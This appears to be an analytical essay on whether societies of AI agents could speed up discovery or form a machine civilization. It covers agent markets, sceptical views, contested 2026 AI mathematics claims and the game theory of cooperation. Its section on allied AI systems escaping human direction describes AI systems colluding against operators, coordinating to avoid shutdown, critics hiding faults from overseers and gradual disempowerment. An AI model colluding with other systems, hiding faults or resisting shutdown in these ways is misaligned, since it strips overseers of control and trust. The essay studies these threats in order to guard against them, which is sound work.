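Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three ways to make AI teams more varied. Engineers can make each instance choose its words more randomly. They can give instances different perspectives, such as asking one to analyse a crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist. Or they can use models with different training data or designs, which are the least likely to make the same mistakes. A team could also combine cautious members with bold ones, since it is hard for one researcher to be both. Singer and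 Garzino Demo expect AI teams to avoid the personal friction that makes diverse human teams difficult. They base their case on formal models and human history, and do not test it on AI teams.

### Specialisation that pays for more specialisation

Better organisation might also help a group grow, which Genewein and colleagues call cooperative self-improvement. Suppose ten agents all write code, read papers and check proofs. If specialising lets each do its share with half the computation, the group can use the other half to run ten more agents. With twenty agents, there may be enough work for one to check only one kind of proof. If that agent is more efficient too, the group can grow again.

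Human societies developed in a similar way. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt, even with every physics book. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this process from the accumulation of written knowledge and from improvements to the design of AI systems, both of which can also be self-reinforcing. It also differs from adding agents on a fixed budget, where coordination overhead eventually outweighs the benefit.

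However, the process depends on specialists being more efficient, and today's specialists often are not, because giving a general model new instructions does not reduce the computation it needs. Genewein and colleagues say current groups often gain from working in parallel instead. Parallel work can produce an answer sooner, but it does not by itself free computation to run more agents. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether cooperative self-improvement will play a major or minor part in AI progress.

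### Markets, reputations and courts for agents

Specialists need a way to find one another and exchange their work. One proposal is a virtual agent economy, in which agents buy and sell services and use prices or auctions to decide who does what. If many agents needed protein simulations, the price would rise and more agents would offer them. Genewein and colleagues think such a market could coordinate vast numbers of agents and solve problems that no participant fully understands.

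In *EpochX*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an early market for people and agents, which they hope will grow into an AI civilization. A customer posts a task and sets aside a payment in credits. Whoever takes the task can pay others to do parts of it, as long as the total stays within the original payment. The credits are released only when the customer accepts the result. Tools and methods that pass a check go into a shared library, and their makers earn more credits when others use them, which gives participants a reason to leave work that later participants can use.

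The evidence so far consists of a few cases, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In one, a participant adapted a video tool from the library to make two advertisements for EpochX, earned 50 credits and added the new tool to the library. In another, a customer rejected a paper on Japan's trade union federation because of thin research and poor charts, then accepted a longer version. Neither case shows that the market did better than the same agents would have done without it. Customer satisfaction is also a weak test of research, since the customer may not know whether the findings are new or correct.

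Participants in a market also need to know whom to trust. EpochX lets them compare tools by past success, speed and cost. But Leibo and colleagues warn that reputations give participants a new way to cheat. For example, an agent that can open many accounts might use them to pose as its own satisfied customers.

Evans and colleagues want institutions to help control agents as well as coordinate them. Companies train models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents, and propose what they call institutional alignment. Their template is a courtroom, which functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill. A role protocol would define what an agent in a given position may and must do, and people would hold some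 of the roles. Institutions could also check each other, as when a labour department's AI system examines a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

Somebody still has to enforce the rules. If a village limits fishing, every family benefits when someone reports those who break the limit, but each would rather leave the reporting to others. The village can pay guards, but then it needs someone to watch the guards. Leibo and colleagues call this a second-order free-rider problem and argue that solving it tends to create another one at a higher level. They think this process could produce ever more sophisticated institutions. They also cite a 2018 simulation by Hughes and colleagues in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource, without being programmed to do so.

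Well-defined roles also do not guarantee independent judgement. Evans and colleagues say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role. But if instances of one model filled every role, the judge could share the attorney's blind spots.

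## The view that more AI agents would not make a civilization or much faster discovery

Some researchers doubt that language models can produce new ideas. If they are right, even a well-run society of agents would mostly rearrange what people already know. Others accept that AI may produce new ideas, but expect the rest of the world to absorb them slowly, or worry that AI draws scientists towards the same few topics. Few of these sceptics think AI is useless to science.

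### Imitation and invention

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to think of a language model as an intelligent agent. They compare it to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people have learned. A market price condenses the circumstances of many producers and buyers into one number, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without hearing of it. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing, so someone who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

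People, unlike markets and libraries, can perceive a changing world, act on it, form theories about it and revise those theories when the evidence goes against them. Farrell and colleagues think that new ideas come from these abilities and that imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated. Language models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, which is a serious weakness in research. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not acquire the human abilities, but they do not expect larger language models to acquire them.

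If this view is right, a million agents built on language models would be a new institution within human civilization, like an excellent library or stock exchange, rather than a second civilization.

The sociologist James Evans, one of the four authors, co-wrote the case for an intelligence explosion among billions of people and agents a year later. Both papers reject the idea of a single superintelligent machine and expect progress to come from combining many perspectives. The 2025 paper proposes "society-like" groups of different models that debate one another, and suggests that they could find connections no person has noticed. The papers disagree about what the members of such a society are. In the 2025 paper, models are a means for people to reach other people's knowledge, while in the 2026 paper, agents coordinate copies of themselves and hold positions in institutions. The two views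 are consistent if agents mainly recombine knowledge and people supply the contact with the world. The intelligence explosion would then depend much more on people than a count of trillions of agents suggests.

The best reply is that models no longer learn only by imitation. Farrell and colleagues describe systems that estimate which words come next in human text. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often on artificial tasks that reward success, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training on human text, or more. A model that is rewarded when its code runs learns from its own attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from games against itself. But this kind of training works best where software can tell whether an attempt has succeeded, and few questions about nature have such a test.

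### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related doubt, the abstraction barrier, which Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, formulated. Models take concepts such as force and causality from human writing, whereas people had to extract them from experience by proposing and testing ideas over millennia. A system that cannot extract concepts from experience might have superhuman speed and memory but remain limited to the concepts people have already given it. Its rising test scores would then measure only its mastery of questions that people know how to ask and mark.

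To illustrate the barrier, they imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but a brilliant person locked in the same library would fail too. Physicists needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, and they had telescopes and laboratories. The thought experiment shows that such discoveries need new observations and many intermediate steps. We would learn more about machines from it if the model could run experiments and had to take only one of those steps, such as inventing calculus.

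The barrier also has a philosophical basis that not everyone will accept. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner argues that computation is not a physical process in its own right, because an experiencing agent must divide continuous physics into meaningful symbols. This argument is about consciousness, so someone could agree that computers experience nothing and still expect them to find useful new concepts, since a concept can be judged by the predictions it allows.

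Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question. Even if it capped each AI system at about human level, they think a large enough group might still surpass human organisations. However, new concepts would have to be tested against the physical world, which could slow progress to the pace of experiments. They also mention systems such as AlphaEvolve, which have already found new mathematical constructions by having a language model propose programs and software score them.

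### The mathematical claims of 2026

Mathematics became a much harder test of these arguments in 2026, when AI companies claimed to have solved problems that had been open for generations. One was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. A group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them.

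Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the agents' work relied heavily on a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed, but the force it required was not smooth. The remaining obstacle was making the force smooth, which the agents appear to have done.

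A system that could only repeat its training data would not have managed this, so the result is strong evidence against the crudest version of the imitation argument. Farrell and colleagues do not hold that version, since they expect models to find unprecedented connections. The result is much weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because the agents completed a human method and nobody has shown that they introduced a concept as new as the concept of force once was. Mathematics also lets a machine check its ideas without contact with the physical world.

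The agents may have had more human help than OpenAI intended. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that anyone saw the work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also says the proofs differ significantly.

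Most of these claims come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. This leaves people to confirm that the statement the software has checked is really the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. How far anyone outside the teams has checked the main claims varies a great deal:

- In May, OpenAI announced a result on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reports that Timothy Gowers and Thomas Bloom co-wrote a paper verifying it. Bloom had previously documented errors by OpenAI, so his support carries some weight.
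- For the September Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's own model wrote the Lean version. Anyone can run the check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that it had been solved, but the magazine still made its own verdict conditional on further scrutiny.
- In October, OpenAI released findings on 377 problems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. Many of the manuscripts have Lean versions, but the others depend on human readers.
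- On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. The same paper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says nobody outside the team has yet reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis. The two articles may be describing different checks.
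- On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force at all. Nobody outside the team has checked this proof, and it depends on a numerical certificate that they have not released.

The Erdős result has the clearest independent check, and the September proof's is nearly as clear. The October and November claims should count for less until other mathematicians have examined them.

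### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that would hold even if AI systems had excellent ideas. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations have to change before a new technology is of much use. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until they redesigned whole factories around the production line.

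Narayanan and Kapoor therefore separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own delays, which are longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Even when people adopt AI quickly, they may use it little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but their use amounted to at most 3.5% of working hours.

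In a later essay, *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the number of papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress. They compare using AI to produce still more papers to widening a highway when a tollbooth is causing the traffic jam. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth extends the comparison by asking why the tollbooth is there.

Genewein and colleagues give two reasons why adoption might be faster this time. Competition tends to remove organisations and states that refuse powerful tools, and AI is quickly becoming cheaper. If the computing cost of a fixed task keeps falling fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The price of electric motors never fell nearly that fast. But lower prices would not shorten drug trials, and hospitals would still need to be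 persuaded that a system is safe, so this reply is much more convincing for software than for medicine.

Mathematics is among the most favourable fields for fast discovery, since it needs no trials or factories. OpenAI's proof and its Lean version together took a little over four days. The slower work of understanding the proofs came afterwards. Buckmaster described the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him as the most horrendous he had ever read, and apologised that one of their papers was "AI slop". Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out. Mathematicians want explanations because a method they understand may help with other problems.

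If discovery can go only as fast as people can understand new results, a million more agents would mainly add to the backlog. Agents could avoid this delay by building on one another's Lean-checked results before anyone understands them. Mathematics might then advance quickly while people gained little from it, at least for a time. Even the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed.

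### More papers on fewer topics

AI could also speed up individual scientists while making science as a whole less exploratory. The main evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Evans also co-wrote this study, which *Nature* published in 2026. The team analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They applied a language model to the titles and abstracts and identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75%, that had used AI.

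Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for the others. These differences may arise because ambitious or well-supported scientists adopt AI sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

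To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how far batches of papers spread. The typical batch of AI papers spread 4.63% less than a batch of other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than those that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that more people were working in parallel without building on one another's results. The availability of data seemed to explain much of the crowding into similar topics, while funding and a topic's original popularity explained almost none of it.

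The 4.63% figure compares the range of topics in AI papers with the range in other papers. Hao and colleagues describe it as a shrinkage in the topics that science studies, but they didn't compare science with and without AI. A cluster of AI papers narrows a field only if it replaces more varied work. Most of the AI papers also used older kinds of machine learning, which need large sets of existing data. An agent that could design and run its own experiments might depend less on existing data, but if many agents have similar ideas, research could become even more concentrated. The study's early results for language models point in the same direction as its other results.

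*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by contrast, finds that research using AI scores higher on two measures of novelty and on citations, though the benefit depends heavily on how scientists use AI. This study and the one by Hao and colleagues can both be right, because each AI paper might be unusual compared with earlier work while AI papers as a group remain close together. Hao and colleagues also found that the work that grew out of a single AI paper covered slightly more ground than the work that grew out of other papers.

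Hao and colleagues left out mathematics, so their figures don't directly apply to the claims of 2026. The evidence from those claims is mixed. OpenAI moved agents away from the other Millennium problems once Navier–Stokes looked most promising, and the rival team was using the same human method on closely related equations. AI is also easiest to test on famous problems with precise statements, and success on them brings the most attention. But OpenAI told different groups of agents to try different approaches, and its October release ranged from algebra and number theory to logic and topology.

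The effect on people may matter more than the choice of problems. In Hao and colleagues' sample, teams that used AI averaged about two junior scientists, compared with almost three in other teams. Buckmaster, a critic of the October release, said within days that it had wiped out whole research programmes and destroyed the careers of young mathematicians. A field that loses its newcomers also loses people who might have asked different questions. Mathematicians may also become more secretive. The Week's *Proof* reports that the writer Zeynep Tufekci asked why they would present early work if an AI company could finish it first. Buckmaster still uses AI tools, but he no longer enters ideas that he considers original.

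## The view that allied AI systems would escape human direction

Sceptics mostly worry that a society of agents would achieve too little. Other writers think it could achieve a great deal and fear that people would have no say in what. Agents that can divide work, keep promises to each other and build on earlier agents' findings could use those abilities for aims that nobody gave them. The argument has four steps:

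1. AI systems come to share an interest that people do not have.
2. They are in contact with one another.
3. They can trust one another more easily than they can trust people.
4. Their faster innovation then serves their own ends and makes them harder to stop.

Few writers rely on all four, and one influential version of the fear needs no alliance at all.

### From a shared interest to an alliance

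Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely mainly on the claims about aims and innovation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow a model more than they design it. Training rewards certain behaviour, but it does not settle what the system will pursue once it has more options. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. A superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at almost all mental work, could similarly end up with strange aims. It could come into conflict with people without hating them, because most aims are easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and people use some of both.

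The book's central scenario involves many copies of one AI system, which would only need to coordinate. An alliance matters when systems have different aims, and Yudkowsky argues that even these systems would have a common interest. Suppose two systems want to fill the world with different things, and people can shut both down. Each would prefer half the world, or a coin toss for all of it, to a shutdown. Their aims need not be similar, as long as they are not exact opposites.

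By the same logic, though, either system could make a deal with people against the other, so differing aims alone don't explain why the two systems would side with each other. The argument therefore depends heavily on trust. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to predict each other's choices by working through each other's reasoning. People could not predict the systems this way, so the systems would have little reason to include people in the deal.

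*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and more than 40 colleagues, gives some support to the claim about trust. An agent dealing with a close copy of itself might reason that the copy will make the same choice it does, so it can expect the copy to cooperate if it cooperates. Agents may also be able to make unusually credible commitments by showing each other how they work. Hammond and colleagues caution that many of these results are still theoretical.

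They also explain why AI systems would not have to seek each other out. Groups of agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to military commanders. As more companies use agents, more agents will deal with each other because their owners have connected them for ordinary commercial reasons.

The same objection applies to the claim about innovation as to the hopeful scenarios. If drug research has to wait for experiments and factories, an alliance of AI systems developing its own technology would have to wait for them too. It would then depend on people for longer, and they would have more time to notice what it was doing.

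### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as one of three ways a group of agents can fail, and the evidence for each is different. They do not predict that AI systems will unite against people.

To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in two.

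Conflict arises when agents have different aims and reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In GovSim, a 2024 test, agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of 15 models, the agents ruined the shared resource in nearly half of the runs. This weakens the case that AI systems would form alliances easily, although the models are now two years old.

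One case of apparent collusion comes from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The programs had probably learned that undercutting a rival does not pay. This suggests that software can learn to cooperate without being programmed to. But because the station owners profited and only their customers lost, it is much weaker evidence that AI systems would cooperate against their own operators. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on AI collusion is either speculative or limited to simple settings.

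They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that another does not, which can lead to deception or a failed bargain.
- **Network effects:** one agent's error spreads through many others.
- **Selection pressures:** competition favours agents with undesirable habits, such as ruthlessness.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents react to each other in a loop. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
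- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats.
- **Emergent agency:** a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups create new openings for attack.

More capable agents should miscoordinate less because they can communicate better, but Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion might get worse. The remedies are also in tension, because agents that were better at keeping promises to each other might have preserved the fish stock in GovSim but would also be more reliable partners in a plot.

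Companies could miss such problems if they test each agent alone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that safety tests on single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading errors. A machine civilization could therefore be unsafe even if every member passed its tests.

### Losing control without an alliance

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if AI systems never ally and each one does what its user asks. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

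If AI systems did most of the work, companies would depend less on people. A company that kept people in every decision would lose business to one that did not. Governments also depend on people, because taxpayers, soldiers and officials can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens.

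Government, culture and the economy might not keep each other in check, because influence between them can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway both politicians and public opinion. A remedy in one can also shift the burden to another. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

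Kulveit and colleagues think the same argument could apply to research. Discovery might speed up enormously while people lost influence over its purpose. In the milder version of their scenario, people grow richer but have less and less say. In the worst version, they cannot afford land or energy because AI systems put both to more profitable use. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make the change harder to reverse. The young mathematicians who now doubt their prospects could be an early example.

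This account requires much less of AI systems than Yudkowsky's does, but it depends on many developments all going the same way. Norway remained a responsive democracy after it found oil, though it had been one for decades before. People would also have years to write new rules while they still held power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If adoption took decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would still exist, but governments would have more chances to respond.

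### Building groups that cannot easily collude

Eric Drexler, who proposed dividing advanced AI into many limited services, thinks the fear that AI systems would unite against humans rests on a mistake. He first made his argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* and returned to it in 2022 and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Collusion, he argues, is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly, know that these conditions hold, and can succeed even if some of them refuse to join. Engineers can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, limiting communication between them, and giving each one a single question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones.

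In Drexler's design, AI models compete to propose plans, and other models compete to find faults in them. People use the critiques to choose a plan. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems report to people on the agents' work. One honest critic can expose a bad plan. If each of 20 critics has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a fault, and their choices are independent, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the critics are copies of one model, they may all make the same choice, which would keep the chance near 90%.

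Yudkowsky answers that systems much cleverer than their designers would find some way to cooperate if all of them gained by it. Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him. He is right that many people have treated collusion as inevitable without showing why. But he has not shown that his arrangements would prevent it among systems far more capable than any that exist, and companies would also have to choose to build those arrangements.

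Amodei's country of geniuses and Patel's automated firm, each built from copies of one model, closely resemble the kind of group in which Drexler says collusion is easy. A machine civilization also needs lasting roles and inherited knowledge, while Drexler's safeguards work partly by limiting memory and communication. His design might still speed up discovery a great deal, but it would be less of a civilization because people would choose the plans and carry knowledge from one project to the next.

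### Giving AI systems something to lose

Another reply is that people could offer AI systems a better deal. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that today's law pushes people and AI systems into a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. An AI system cannot own property or sue over a broken promise, so it has little reason to rely on people's good behaviour.

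Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, and each side would have future gains to protect. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* says that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, would have little effect by itself.

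Trade could keep the peace if it were worth more to an AI system than attacking people. Suppose trade with people is worth 10 units a year to the system, and it values each year's trade at 90% of the previous year's. All its trade from now on is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. If it could seize human property worth 150 but would lose 80 in the fight, it would gain only 70, so it would do better to keep trading. If new technology cut its losses to 20, it would gain 130, so it would do better to attack. Fast innovation could therefore undermine the peace unless it also made trade more valuable or people harder to defeat.

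Thompson (2025) is more hopeful in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. In his model, even a greedy superintelligence would stop short of taking everything "under surprisingly weak conditions". He draws partly on the economics of dictatorship, in which a ruler who expects to take a share of a country's output for years gains by leaving people able to produce. This argument addresses the fear of extinction better than the fear of losing control, because the subjects of a far-sighted dictator still do not direct him.

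Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would have much to sell. A less productive partner can still gain from trade, but the gain may not cover the cost of living. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, yet most owners stopped keeping them.

Economic rights could also worsen the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They suggest, among other safeguards, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets, which is nearly the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein want. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a violent break or a slow loss of influence is the greater danger.

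### Mixed institutions

Evans and colleagues propose that people and AI systems share institutions, which would make a contest between the two less likely. They borrow the US founders' principle that no concentration of power should regulate itself. For example, a court's AI system might examine whether a government agency's risk assessments are constitutional, and a financial regulator would need its own AI to detect collusion among trading systems.

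Human institutions have long experience with collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes public rules to govern collusion among agents in simulated markets, describes a survey of the usual tools against it: penalties, audits, changes to market design, and leniency for cartel members who confess. The survey also identifies difficulties in applying these tools to AI. An investigator may not know which agent caused the harm, and an agent's identity is far less fixed than a person's. Leniency works on a cartel because each member fears that another will confess first, but that pressure might be absent among copies of one model. Regulators would also have to distinguish harmful collusion from the cooperation that makes a group useful.

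Such checks work only while the people who carry them out can understand what they are checking. If a judge has to ask one AI system whether another has behaved properly, her independence depends on how different the two systems are.

### Observations that would count

The fear of alliances would be much better supported if agents from different companies, with different aims, repeatedly protected each other against their operators even when this set back their assigned tasks. The support would be stronger still if this behaviour became more common as models improved. Groups of instances from one company, such as the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026, are weaker evidence.

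Drexler's case would be stronger if varied groups of critics kept reporting faults even when all of them would benefit from staying silent. Researchers would have to plant the faults themselves, because a group that hides a problem well looks the same as one with nothing to hide. Success with today's models would not persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that methods that work on weaker systems could fail the first time a system is strong enough to defeat humans. Their position is coherent, but little evidence could count against it before such a system exists. One example would be reliable knowledge of the goals a model had acquired in training.

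Trade is easier to test on a small scale. Researchers could give some agents property and enforceable contracts, withhold them from others, and see which group keeps its agreements when it could gain by cheating. For mixed institutions, the important test would be whether an AI auditor catches misconduct by a system from its own model family, and whether humans then make a decision that changes what the system does.

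Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, by tracking workers' share of national income, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much AI spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. If human influence fell on these measures and elections had less and less effect, their account would look right even if no AI systems had colluded. It would look wrong if voters could still redirect both the money and the research with AI doing much more of the work.

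## When AI systems with different aims keep cooperating

People who hope for a machine civilization and people who fear an AI alliance both assume that AI systems with different aims can keep cooperating even when each could gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes conditions under which such cooperation can last. Researchers have begun to test whether language models cooperate under those conditions.

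### Meeting again

The research agents of the rival drug companies discussed earlier could exchange lists of failed compounds. If both agents share, each earns 3 points. If both withhold, each earns 1. If only one shares, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. These payoffs make the exchange a prisoner's dilemma. An agent earns more by withholding, whether the other shares (5 instead of 3) or withholds (1 instead of 0), so two agents that meet only once will both withhold.

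If the agents may meet again, cheating today can cost them later. Suppose each agent shares until the other withholds, and from then on always withholds, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. After each exchange, there is a chance δ of another. An agent that keeps sharing can expect a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that cheats straight away earns 5 once and 1 in every later exchange, for an expected total of

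5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Sharing is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that value the agents would meet only twice on average, so cooperation does not require a long relationship.

More forgiving strategies need a higher chance of meeting again to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the other agent's last move. An agent that cheats a tit-for-tat partner gains 2 points now. It can restore cooperation by sharing in the next exchange while its partner withholds, but it loses 3 points by doing so. Cheating is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the expected loss of 3δ, where δ is the chance of meeting again, so the threshold for cooperation rises to two-thirds.

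Cooperation also depends on the agents not knowing which exchange will be the last. If they knew, both would withhold in that exchange. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the one before it, so they would withhold there too, and so on back to the first. Even above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not certain, because when both agents always withhold, neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

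The chance that AI systems will meet again depends partly on memory. An instance that stops when its task ends has no future cooperation to protect, unless a successor inherits its notes and deals with the same partners.

### Reputation

Agents in a large group may rarely meet the same partner twice. Cooperation can still last if they help those known to have helped others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) and other work call this indirect reciprocity.

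The usual model is the donor game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Suppose donors refuse anyone they know to have refused others, and help everyone else. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. An agent that helps gives up c as donor and receives b as recipient, a net gain of b − c. An agent that refuses gives up nothing, but receives b only from donors who don't know its record, a gain of (1 − q)b on average. Helping gains more when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b. If the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, donors must know the record more than half the time for helping to be the better choice.

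*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains a weakness of this rule. If some agents would help anyone, even a known cheat, they do as well as careful agents while there are no cheats. They can therefore become common, and cheats can then exploit them. More stable norms treat refusing to help a cheat as justified, so the refusal doesn't harm the refusing agent's reputation. But to judge whether a refusal was justified, others need to know the record of the agent that was refused.

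Software makes such records easy to store, but somebody has to keep them accurate. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* points out that the classic models often assume central monitoring, which a scattered population of agents may lack. An agent can also escape a bad record if it can open a new account.

### Promises that others can check

Reputation and repeated contact offer little protection in a single large exchange between strangers. One drug company's agent might promise to send its list as soon as it receives the other's, but once it has read that list, it has no reason to keep the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both agents would gain if they could bind themselves in advance, as people do with contracts and deposits.

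Software may offer another way, because a program can show another program how it will decide. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could expect to do better by submitting a different one, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains.

In the simplest example, each player submits a program that shares if the other program has the same code and withholds otherwise. Both programs share, so each player earns 3. A player who switched to any other program would face an opponent that withholds, and could earn at most 1. The two players can therefore cooperate even if they never meet again.

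An extra space in one program would be enough to end this cooperation. Theorists have therefore designed programs that look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, even if its code is different from theirs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) works out what happens between every pair in a library of eight programs, with proofs in Lean. But *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, where analysing an opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

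Near-identical copies might cooperate without reading each other's code, because each can expect the other to choose as it does. If the other copy makes the same choice with probability p, an agent that shares can expect a payoff of 3p, while one that withholds can expect p + 5(1 − p). Sharing is therefore better even when the copies don't always match, as long as p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

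Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should share with its copy because the copy will probably make the same choice. Some say it should still withhold, because its choice does not cause the copy's and withholding leaves it better off whatever the copy does. Others say its choice is evidence of what the copy will do, and that it should take this evidence into account.

Neither idea applies cleanly to language models. A model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can reliably predict from them how it will act in a particular deal. Companies also keep the weights of many leading models secret. Even if a company published them, another agent would need proof that the model was running those weights. The model's choice would still depend on its private instructions, its notes and usually some randomness in how it picks words.

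Those instructions and notes also weaken the argument about copies. Two instances with the same weights may reason quite differently if their owners tell them to protect different companies. Small differences in training can matter too. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that variants of related versions of a model could produce systematically different behaviour in groups.

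One partial solution is to have language models write short programs that play for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* reports that models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. Another player can check such a program far more easily than it can check a model, but it still needs assurance that the model can't override the program.

### Two experiments from 2024

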